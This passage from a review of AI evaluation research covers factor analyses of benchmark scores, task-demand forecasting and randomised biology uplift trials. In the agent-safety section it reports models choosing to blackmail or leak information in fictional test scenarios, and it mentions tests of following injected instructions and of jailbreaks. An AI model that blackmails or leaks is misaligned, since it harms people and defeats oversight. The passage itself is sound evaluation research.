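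Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They chose the number of factors using Kaiser's rule and a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variation. Some of the groupings don't match obvious categories. For example, two question-answering tests, one on graduate-level science and one on trivia, were grouped under different factors, while a mathematics test was grouped with a test of faithful summaries. The eight factors reappeared when Maimon and colleagues left out 30% of the models, but some are weak. The factor they named social and ethical judgment has no loading above 0.38, so it explains at most 14% of the variation in any task.

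More recent work mostly finds one large factor and at least one smaller one. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied parallel analysis to the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and kept one factor, which explained 75% of the variation. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explains almost 70% of the variation, but parallel analysis kept up to three factors.

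Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures on more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark best predicted answers kept out of the analysis, with an average error of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.22 for six unrelated abilities and 0.23 for a general factor alone. These differences are small, but the structure with six unrelated abilities fitted the correlations between questions clearly worse.

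### Whether the general factor is shrinking

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tracked the general factor over time using four benchmarks. The factor accounted for 92% of the variation in scores among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven from the following six months, and 64% among four released after that. Krakauer links the fall to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and interprets it as a sign that models are becoming more specialised.

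Four models are too few to show this, as Krakauer partly concedes. Scores from four models can vary along only three dimensions, so the first dimension would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. Models from one short period also span a narrow range of ability, which lowers the correlations among their scores (range restriction). When Krakauer pooled the models and added them in order of release, the first dimension's share stayed above 90%.

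Comparing models released at different times inflates the general factor, because newer models do better than older ones at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, the first dimension's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, which still indicates a strong general factor.

He also removed the general factor and correlated what remained of the scores. The average correlation was −0.24, which he takes as a sign of specialisation that the general factor had hidden. However, the removal alone would produce almost the same number, because the general factor here is nearly a plain average of the five scores. Once it is removed, each model's remaining scores must sum to roughly zero, and five equally variable quantities that sum to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition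 mathematics stayed positively correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with coding, though the first correlation was strong in one period and weak in the next.

### Why the counts differ

| Study | Models | Tests | Rule | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Kaiser's rule | 1 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1, with a second in the final model |
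| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variation | 8 |

The studies with 12 tests or fewer kept one factor, and those with 19 or more kept several. This is partly because a factor can show up only if several tests share it. If a battery has only one cyber test, any ability specific to cyber tasks can't be distinguished from noise in that test's scores, so a one-factor result can't show whether cyber ability is separate.

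The rule for choosing the number of factors also affects the result, since Kaiser's rule tends to keep more factors than parallel analysis does. Analysts can then rotate the factors they keep, which means replacing them with combinations that fit the data equally well and are easier to name. Rotation often spreads a general factor over several narrower ones. In the study by Burnell and colleagues, the largest rotated factor accounts for 33% of the variation. But the study's 27 tasks correlate at 0.56 on average, so a single dimension must account for at least 58%. The same data can therefore be accurately described as having three nameable factors or one strong general dimension.

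Large samples of models are also less informative than they look because, as Hardy and colleagues point out, many leaderboard entries are modified or merged copies of a few base models.

The number of factors is therefore a poor basis for choosing categories. It is more useful to check whether scores on the tests in a proposed category correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on other tests.

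### A direct test of categories

Epoch AI measured the correlations among about 15 benchmarks, which it sorted by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones, so knowing whether two benchmarks share a category helps only a little in predicting how strongly they correlate.

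By a rough calculation that assumes all the benchmarks behave alike, general ability would account for 68% of the variation in a typical benchmark's scores, the category for only another 11%, and the individual benchmark for the remaining 21%. Two categories, each measured with an unlimited number of benchmarks, would then correlate at about 0.86, which is 0.68 / (0.68 + 0.11). These categories are therefore borderline, because in the simulations of human tests described earlier, category scores usually passed Haberman's rule only when that correlation was below about 0.85.

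Epoch AI warns that the correlations rest on few observations, with some pairs of benchmarks having only five models in common. The correlations also depend on the range of the models' release dates. METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete covers models from 2019 to 2025, while a benchmark of long-story comprehension covers only models released since December 2024, so its correlations with other benchmarks can more easily be low. If mixing old and new models inflates both medians, the gap between categories could be larger among the latest models, the ones developers have to make decisions about.

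### The second dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what variation in benchmark scores remains after the general dimension. It uses principal component analysis, which is similar to factor analysis but doesn't separate out the variation specific to each test. The first component captures about half of the variation, and every benchmark contributes positively to it. The second component is borderline by parallel analysis, and the rest look like noise.

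Models score high on the second component if they do well at agentic tasks (operating a computer or doing office work over many steps) but badly at understanding images and video and at the hardest mathematics. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest were all OpenAI models. The pattern fits Anthropic's public emphasis on agentic coding, so the component may reflect one company's priorities more than a natural division between abilities.

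Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled them in using scores from the five most similar models. This could make the data look simpler than they are and hide small dimensions.

Even a weak dimension of this kind matters for dangerous capabilities, because cyber attacks and AI research projects are long agentic tasks. Two models with the same general score could differ in how well they perform such tasks.

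### One deep ability or many separate ones

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why a single dimension accounts for so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and must be improved separately, but developers pay to improve them all at once because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

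The history of AI partly supports each view. Early large language models learned only to predict web text, yet they beat specialised systems at many language tasks, which suggests that the general factor reflects something deep. But AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence, though it adds that such training might still generalise well. The study by Burnell and colleagues also points towards the contingent view. Models with extra training to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting text (−0.50). The study compared existing models, which differ in other ways too, so it doesn't prove that the training caused either difference.

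The two explanations imply different results when a developer trains a model hard on one dangerous skill, such as finding software flaws. If ability is deep, the training either makes the model better at everything or achieves little. A rising general score would then be a warning, and a separate cyber score would only make the estimate more precise. It would also be hard to build a highly capable model that is bad at hacking. If ability is contingent, the model could become a much better hacker while its general score stayed flat, and only a cyber test would reveal the change. But the developer could also leave out that training and keep most of the model's other abilities.

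High correlations among past models can't rule out the second case. Suppose cyber scores and general scores have correlated at 0.9 so far. The typical error in predicting one from the other is then √(1 − 0.81), or 0.44 standard deviations. A model with average general ability and a cyber score two standard deviations above average would exceed its predicted cyber score by more than four times that error. Such a model would look almost impossible based on past models, but perhaps only because nobody had tried to build one.

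Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that was not in their training data, and checking whether the scores still follow general capability. This is difficult for outsiders, who rarely know what the training data contained. A developer could run a cleaner experiment by training copies of one model on different skills and measuring what else improves. More factor analysis would not show what causes the correlations, because the method only describes them. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, similarly argues that a general factor can usefully describe how abilities correlate even if nothing inside the model corresponds to it.

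### Correlations among dangerous-capability tests

Few published studies report how scores on biology, cyber and AI-research tests correlate across models, although these correlations would show whether the developers' categories are distinct. This is partly because existing tests belong to particular developers, cover only one capability, or produce results that can't be combined into a single profile, according to *FUSE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for such tests.

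The nearest figure comes from Ilić and Gignac, who combined exam questions on medical genetics, clinical knowledge, ageing and sexuality into a health score, and questions on computer security, marketing and general facts into a miscellaneous score. The two scores correlated at 0.98. This suggests multiple-choice tests of knowledge in different fields rank models almost identically, at least across a wide range of mostly small models. The correlation is weak evidence about practical skill, and computer security was only one part of the miscellaneous score.

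Two other studies cover the relevant subjects but measure willingness, either alone or alongside ability. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether models choose to use dangerous capabilities in scenarios on biology, chemistry, cyber attack and self-proliferation. It found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safe behaviour. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) plots models' hazardous biological knowledge against how often they refuse harmful requests and finds that the two may be independent. Both results support separating what a model can do from what it tends to do, as the Army's data did for soldiers. Neither shows whether biology and cyber are separate abilities. The second study also had scores on LAB-Bench, the benchmark of practical biology tasks, but averaged them into its measure of overall capability, so it did not test whether they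 provided separate information.

The missing analysis would not be very hard. Testers would give the same models at least three biology tests, three cyber tests and three AI-research tests, remove the part of each score that general benchmarks predict, and check whether tests in the same category still correlate. *AGC-Bench* did something similar for creativity. After it controlled for fluid reasoning, one factor still accounted for 76.8% of the variation across six creative domains, down from 81.5%. Fluid reasoning is only one part of general ability, so a study of dangerous capabilities should remove a broader measure. It should also include enough recent models of similar overall strength.

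## Prediction tests: whether several scores forecast better than one

Even if biology tests correlated more strongly with one another than with cyber tests, a developer would still need to know whether a separate biology score makes forecasts more accurate. Held-out prediction tests this directly. An analyst sets some results aside, uses the rest to build one forecasting rule from a single general score and another from several scores, then checks which rule's forecasts come closer to the results set aside.

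### Why some results have to be set aside

Adding scores to a forecasting rule almost never worsens its fit to the data used to build it, even if the new scores are noise. With ten models and nine scores for each, a weighted sum plus a constant can usually match any set of outcomes exactly, even random numbers. A rule fitted to random numbers would give a worthless forecast for an eleventh model. An extra score improves forecasts on held-out data only if the information it provides outweighs the error it adds.

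A common measure of forecasting success is

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

where *y* is the actual result, *ŷ* the forecast and *ȳ* the average result. A value of 1 means perfect forecasts, and 0 means forecasts no better than guessing the average every time. On held-out data, *R*² can be negative.

Counting factors doesn't show whether several scores forecast better than one. A skill that matters for only two tests in a large battery may be too small to count as a factor and still improve forecasts for those two. A large factor can also be useless for a particular forecast. Even if models differed clearly in their skill at poetry, a poetry score would do little to predict which of them could break into a bank's computers.

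### Forecasting scores on work-like benchmarks

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, counted factors and tested predictions on the same data, a 6 July 2026 snapshot of the public leaderboard run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The snapshot included 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Four benchmarks imitate paid or practical work: professional tasks, command-line tasks, banking procedures and customer service with software tools. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had all twelve scores.

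The work benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. The first eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a possible 12, and the second was 0.91, well below the threshold of 1.57 set using random data. Removing the trend over release dates still left one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the four work benchmarks did group together, but the group also included a test of broad factual knowledge.

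For the prediction test, Zhu forecast the models' scores on each work benchmark from their scores on the other eleven benchmarks. The models were in five groups, and the forecasts for each group came from a rule built on the other four.

| Information used in the forecast | Held-out *R*² |
|---|---|
| Release timing and scale | 0.459 |
| Average of the other eleven scores | 0.771 |
| Three factors from the other eleven scores | 0.808 |
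| Three factors plus details of the model | 0.800 |

Three factors predicted better than one index, even though the estimated number of factors was one. They reduced the unexplained share of the variation from about 23% to 19%. Mean squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), and the improvement was nearly the same when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model. The first factor alone had an *R*² of only 0.110, so the plain average is the fairer single score to compare with the three factors.

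The result depends on the forecasting method. The figures for the average and the three factors come from ridge regression, which adds up weighted scores and keeps the weights small. With random forests, which sort models into groups using a series of cut-offs, the three factors had a mean squared error of 0.47, about double the 0.24 for the average. The average also forecast better with gradient boosting, another method based on cut-offs. Ridge regression was more accurate than either method with both kinds of input, which is a good reason to prefer it, but the analysis plan had not named a method in advance. Methods based on cut-offs probably need more than 96 examples to learn a smooth trend across three factors.

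The gain also wasn't specific to work. Three factors improved forecasts of the other eight benchmarks slightly more, by 0.048 on average. This suggests that the leaderboard measures more than one thing, but it doesn't show that "work" is a useful category. Some of the gain may come from near-duplicate benchmarks. When Zhu forecast scores on one command-line benchmark, the eleven predictors included a harder benchmark from the same family. A plain average gives the harder benchmark the same weight as a physics test, while a rule with three factors can give it more. Zhu did not withhold all four work benchmarks at once, which would have been a stricter test.

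Much of the general score's success comes from progress over time. Release date accounts for about half of the variation in the leading factor (*R*² = 0.505), and release timing and scale alone predict nearly half of the variation in the work benchmarks. The trend doesn't much help a developer compare two models released in the same month. Removing it lowered the leading factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the sample is so small that the true drop could be anywhere from zero to 33 percentage points.

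Zhu tested no outcome outside the leaderboard, so the results are evidence about how tests relate to each other, as are the results of studies that used one work sample to predict another.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

Zhu forecast which models would do well on a benchmark. A developer may also want to know which tasks a particular model can do, for example which steps of an attack. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called ADeLe, which rates tasks and models on the same 18 scales.

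Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and spotting relevant information. Five cover fields of knowledge, and the last two cover how unusual a task is and how long it would take a person. Each scale runs from 0, meaning the task doesn't require the ability, to 5 or above, and has a written guide that describes every level and gives three examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o used these guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample and settled on consensus ratings. GPT-4o's agreement with those ratings averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect. A nineteenth rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

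A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, Zhou and colleagues used only questions that placed no higher demand on any other scale. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should fail about half the questions at that level. This score doesn't depend on which other models are in the study, whereas factor scores can change whenever researchers add a model to the data.

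For the main forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest for each of 15 models. Each forest used a question's 19 ratings to estimate the probability that the model would answer correctly. They compared these forests with two alternatives that used the question's text: a small Llama model fine-tuned to forecast success, and a random forest using word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers.

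The table gives two measures of accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a forecast assigns a higher probability to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong, so guessing scores 0.5. Calibration error is the typical gap between the forecast probability and the actual success rate. All figures are averages weighted toward stronger models.

| Basis of the forecast | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks | Calibration error, familiar tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
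|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.043 | 0.075 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.032 | 0.047 |

The ratings separated successes from failures on new tasks only slightly better than the fine-tuned model did, but the probabilities based on them were much more accurate. That matters in a safety decision, where a forecast of 5% should mean that the model being tested succeeds about one time in twenty. When Zhou and colleagues withheld whole benchmarks, the AUROC for the ratings fell further, to about 0.75, though it fell more for the alternatives.

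Microsoft helped develop the method, and its article *ADeLe* reports about 88% accuracy in forecasting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. This figure is probably the AUROC of 0.88 for forecasts about GPT-4o, which comes from familiar tasks and is not the percentage of forecasts that were correct. On new tasks, the AUROC was 0.85. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always forecasting success would be 71% accurate, and any accuracy figure for GPT-4o should be compared with that baseline.

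### How many scales, and which ones

In the supplement to their *Nature* paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) checked how much each part of the scheme contributed. With only the six most useful ratings, the AUROC on new tasks fell from 0.81 to 0.78. With the ratings merged into 11 broader groups, it was 0.80. Most of the predictive power therefore remained with far fewer scores. However, the most useful ratings differed between families of models, so a short list chosen using one company's models might work less well for another's.

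Three ratings that describe the form of the question rather than a particular ability reached 0.70 by themselves: how unusual the question is, how long it takes and how hard the answer is to guess. A test of dangerous knowledge could have the same weakness, predicting success on other multiple-choice tests partly because they share its format.

The supplement also compared different ways of dividing the same tasks, this time using forecasts from a simple formula that compares a model's abilities with a task's demands. ADeLe's scales had an AUROC of 0.76. Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education that runs from recalling facts to evaluating ideas, had 0.70. A division by type of request, such as summarising or reviewing, had 0.67. ADeLe has three times as many scales as either alternative, which may explain part of its lead. Developers could compare their own categories this way, dividing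 a set of tasks by threat, by attack step and by ability to see which division forecasts best.

The 20 benchmarks include law-school admission questions, mathematics, chemistry, medical calculations and reasoning about dates, but none tests a dangerous capability. Zhou and colleagues describe their work as "purely focused on capabilities" and leave safety-related demands to future research. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the paper's co-authors, suggests extending the method to models' tendencies, which could help in tests of alignment and control.

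Testers could already rate the steps of a cyber attack on the existing scales, but the forecasts would be for tasks unlike those in the training data, which is where ADeLe did worst. Most of ADeLe's questions have a single correct answer, while an attack may take hundreds of actions and allow the model to recover from mistakes. The scales would also need more difficult levels, because the best models in the study often succeeded on questions rated 5, and today's models are considerably stronger.

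### General knowledge and misbehaviour

A general score that predicts success at ordinary tasks may not predict how a model behaves. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, a July 2026 audit of agent-safety benchmarks, Wang, Han and colleagues gave models two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, and combined the results into one score. They compared this score with the models' success at 40 simulated customer-service tasks, and with how the models behaved in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information.

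The knowledge score had a rank correlation of +0.60 with task success among 20 models and −0.44 with the misbehaviour measure among 21 models. Higher scores on the misbehaviour measure mean safer behaviour, so more knowledgeable models tended to blackmail or leak more often.

The second correlation is uncertain, since its 95% interval runs from −0.85 to +0.09 and so includes zero. When Wang and colleagues extended the comparison to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16, and among the 19 new models alone it was +0.07. These results give little reason to think that knowledge makes models more dangerous. There is better evidence that knowledge relates differently to the two outcomes. On the 20 models with both results, the correlations differed by 1.00, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.48. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the customer-service test on the newer models, so it is not known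 whether this difference holds for them.

Models with similar knowledge scores also behaved very differently. OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaking in 99% of decisions, xAI's Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. Knowing who built a model would probably help forecast such behaviour more than knowing its general score, although the study can't show which of the developers' choices caused the difference.

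### Whether a safety score does better

Tests grouped under "agent safety" measure different things, so that category doesn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues compared three safety benchmarks on the same 18 models. One tests whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour in records of other agents, another whether it follows malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads, and the third, AgentHarm, whether it carries out harmful tasks. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest model on AgentHarm but the worst at recognising harmless records as harmless.

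AgentHarm did predict resistance to jailbreaks well. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for the knowledge score, AgentHarm's correlation with jailbreak resistance was +0.72 across 19 models, while the knowledge score's own correlation was only +0.08 across 21 models. A useful category should produce this pattern, but both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so the result is closer to agreement between two tests of the same tendency than to a forecast of real harm. AgentHarm's adjusted correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaking was just +0.13, so a score for refusing harmful requests is a poor substitute for one that measures whether a model misbehaves on its own initiative.

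AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. A weak model can therefore score well because it is incompetent, and a more capable version may score worse even if it is no more willing to do harm. Testers who want to forecast either ability or willingness need to record refusals and failures separately.

The audit shows how easily a small comparison can suggest a pattern that isn't there. Among seven models, those better at recognising harmless records seemed worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When sets of seven were drawn at random from those 18, a quarter of them had a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, whether positive or negative.

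### Persuasion as a test case

Persuasion is a convenient case for checking what a general score misses, because researchers can measure its effect on people without causing a catastrophe. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 participants. They tested 19 language models, including some they had trained specifically to persuade, on 707 political issues.

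*Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (University of Oxford, 2025) reports that model size had only a modest effect on how persuasive a model was. The instructions given to the model mattered more, as did post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from large amounts of general text. With suitable fine-tuning, very small, widely available models became as persuasive as huge commercial ones. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the effect to methods that get a model to produce a lot of information quickly during a conversation.

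These experiments tested what causes persuasiveness, so they don't establish how strongly a general score correlates with it. Even if general ability is only a weak cause, general scores might predict persuasiveness fairly well across released models, because the companies with the most capable models may also do the most post-training. Model size also tends to go with general ability but isn't the same thing.

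They do show how such a correlation could fail. If somebody downloads a small model and trains it to persuade, it could become as persuasive as a much larger model, while its scores in mathematics and science would probably barely change. Persuasion therefore needs its own test, and testers need to train and instruct the model as a determined user would. If anyone can download a model, the original version's score may understate how persuasive users could make it.

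A general score could even fall as a model becomes more persuasive. *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*, Beckwith's summary from the publisher of *Science*, describes a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy in the experiments. Training a model to persuade might therefore lower a developer's general score if that score rewards factual accuracy.

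## Randomised trials in biology: written tests against laboratory work

As with persuasion, researchers have measured dangerous capabilities in biology by their effect on people. In 2025, two groups tested what beginners in biology could do with AI models of the same generation, one at a computer and the other in a laboratory. Both compared people who had models with people who had only the internet. Developers' written tests resemble the computer study, but the harm they worry about is closer to the laboratory work.

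The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites two earlier studies that gave little cause for alarm. In an OpenAI study of 100 people, participants planning a biological threat did at most slightly better with GPT-4 than with the internet alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. In an exercise by the think tank RAND, attack plans written with a model's help were no more viable than plans written without it.

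### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave eight sets of biology tasks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. The data company Scale AI ran the study with SecureBio, a biosecurity research group. Some tasks were multiple-choice questions and others took up to 13 hours. The participants who had access to language models could use several at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

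After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with them, or about three and a half times as high. That ratio is the one to compare with the success rates in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as "4.16 times more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) with and without models.

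The gain varied a lot between tasks.

| Task set | Novices without models | Novices with models | Ratio | Experts without models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (practical troubleshooting) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 31.0% |
| One part of a coding benchmark | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | not reported |
| Long-form virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | not reported |

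The last row is probably an exception because everyone in the long-form virology task received the research paper that contained most of what they needed, so people without a model could read it themselves. Zhang and colleagues also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models refused some requests. Still, uplift depends on what the comparison group has, so a model that finds an obscure paper helps a great deal only if the user doesn't already have it.

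The novices who used models beat the experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert score. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so this doesn't show that the novices had become as capable as experts.

Only part of the study was randomised. The 47 people with a scientific or technical background were randomly assigned to work with or without access to models, and each usually did one long task. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy took the question-based tests, alternating between having access and not having it. Alternation controls for differences between people, but ten people is a small sample for generalising about novices.

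The models often did better without the novices. On a test of molecular biology, a model alone scored 49.2%, while novices with models scored 25.3% and experts scored 32.5%. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that uplift studies always measure people alone, the model alone and the two together. Without the model-alone score, testers can't tell whether a low combined score reflects a weak model or a user who isn't getting the best out of a strong one.

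### Novices in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and stricter trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks. They received training only in safety and general model use, and the staff who assessed their work didn't know who had used a model.

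The participants worked on five tasks. Three formed the core workflow: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. These represented the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

Only four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the core workflow. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting a novice's chances by about three quarters or more than doubling them.

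The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture. The success rate was 68.8% with models and 55.3% without, just short of statistical significance (*P* = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (*P* = 0.025). That *P* value overstates the strength of the evidence, because people chose whether to keep attending, and those who stayed in one group may have differed from those who stayed in the other. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

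Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in one statistical model, which lets results on one task inform the estimates for the others and allows for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that an AI model makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI models help at all at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it is more exploratory than the main result.

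Models also seemed to help people get further before failing. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps across the four tasks after basic liquid handling. For 21 of them, all but the final step of assembling DNA, the completion rate was higher in the group with models. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries forward. In separate analyses of each task, the estimated probability that models helped ranged from 81% to 96%.

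### How much the laboratory trial can rule out

The trial was too small for the success rates it found. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of people would finish without models and 40.4% with them. By a rough calculation, they would have needed about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of novices would finish without models and 27% with them. Both figures were much too high, but their ratio, 2.25, is within the trial's interval. The trial therefore shows clearly that they overestimated novices' ability, and less clearly that they overestimated how much the models help.

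Whether an upper limit of 2.62 is reassuring depends on how large an effect would be worrying. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest designing studies to detect the smallest effect that matters for safety, and give a fivefold improvement as an example. The pooled estimate from the laboratory makes a fivefold average effect unlikely, but on the Virology Capabilities Test, models of the same generation raised novices' scores by a factor of 5.4. A developer using a fivefold threshold would have reached opposite conclusions from the two studies.

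Some of this gap comes from the design of the studies. One counted correct answers, while the other counted finished procedures. A mistake at any step of a procedure can undo weeks of work, so the chance of finishing is the product of the chances of success at each step. The participants also differed. A cleaner comparison would have the same people answer written questions about a procedure and then attempt it.

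The two studies also can't provide a correlation between a test and its criterion, because participants in both could switch between models and neither study has a separate outcome for each model. Hong and colleagues chose models that did well on written biology tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, so their results show that a high score didn't guarantee a large benefit. The results don't show whether a higher-scoring model would have helped more than a lower-scoring one.

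### Where people failed

In November 2026, SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the DNA-assembly task. The reanalysis used participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to work out where each person in the model group had gone wrong. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right parts from a list and the right method for joining them. Both choices need only a computer, so a model should help most with them.

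In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had requested the right ones. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong parts, and their notebooks showed that they often used the wrong ones. Because only 12 people completed the task, the original figure made it look as though most had known what to do but lacked the skill to do it.

| What happened to the 77 people with models | Original count | Reanalysis |
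|---|---|---|
| Requested no materials | 17 | 17 |
| Chose the wrong parts | 4 | 27 |
| Chose the right parts but the wrong method | not separated | 4 |
| Made the right choices but did not succeed | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

Of the 60 people who requested materials, 33 used the right parts, 29 of those also used the right method, and 12 of those succeeded. The number who could have failed only through poor laboratory work falls from 44 to 17, and the success rate among people who made the right choices rises from 21% to 41%.

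If everyone who requested materials had received and followed correct advice, and had then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. This is a best case because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful or able in the laboratory, so the others might have succeeded less often even with the right parts.

In the transcripts, the models often gave incorrect advice, which suggests they caused some of these failures. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that models frequently recommended the wrong sequences and materials. But participants may have made other wrong choices because they left out information the model needed or ignored a correct answer.

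The published counts also cover only the participants who had models, so we can't tell from them whether the models gave worse guidance than a web search. They cover only one task, DNA assembly. Few participants managed to produce the virus either, so fixing the advice on assembly might have raised completion of the whole workflow only a little.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that mid-2025 models made, and that they handle badly written questions, the kind beginners write, much better. These improvements suggest that a new laboratory trial would find more uplift, but the reanalysis did not test the improved advice in the laboratory.

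### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down or to teach except by practice. If laboratory work depends on it heavily, a model that communicates in text can't help a beginner much, and written tests will overstate the danger. Some commentators took Active Site's result as confirmation of this, while others replied that the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough.

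Several of the trial's results suggest that the barrier is real. Most people with access to models that had done very well on written virology questions still failed. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique and the look of healthy cells are easier to show than to describe. Those who used models more didn't succeed more often at cell culture. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think the models had helped them less, while people without models increasingly believed they were missing out. Even in the reanalysis, 17 of the 29 people who had chosen the right parts and method failed.

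SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) make the opposing case in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They argue that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without. Learning to follow a procedure from start to finish and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They accept that this last skill is a real obstacle for novices, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse don't require it.

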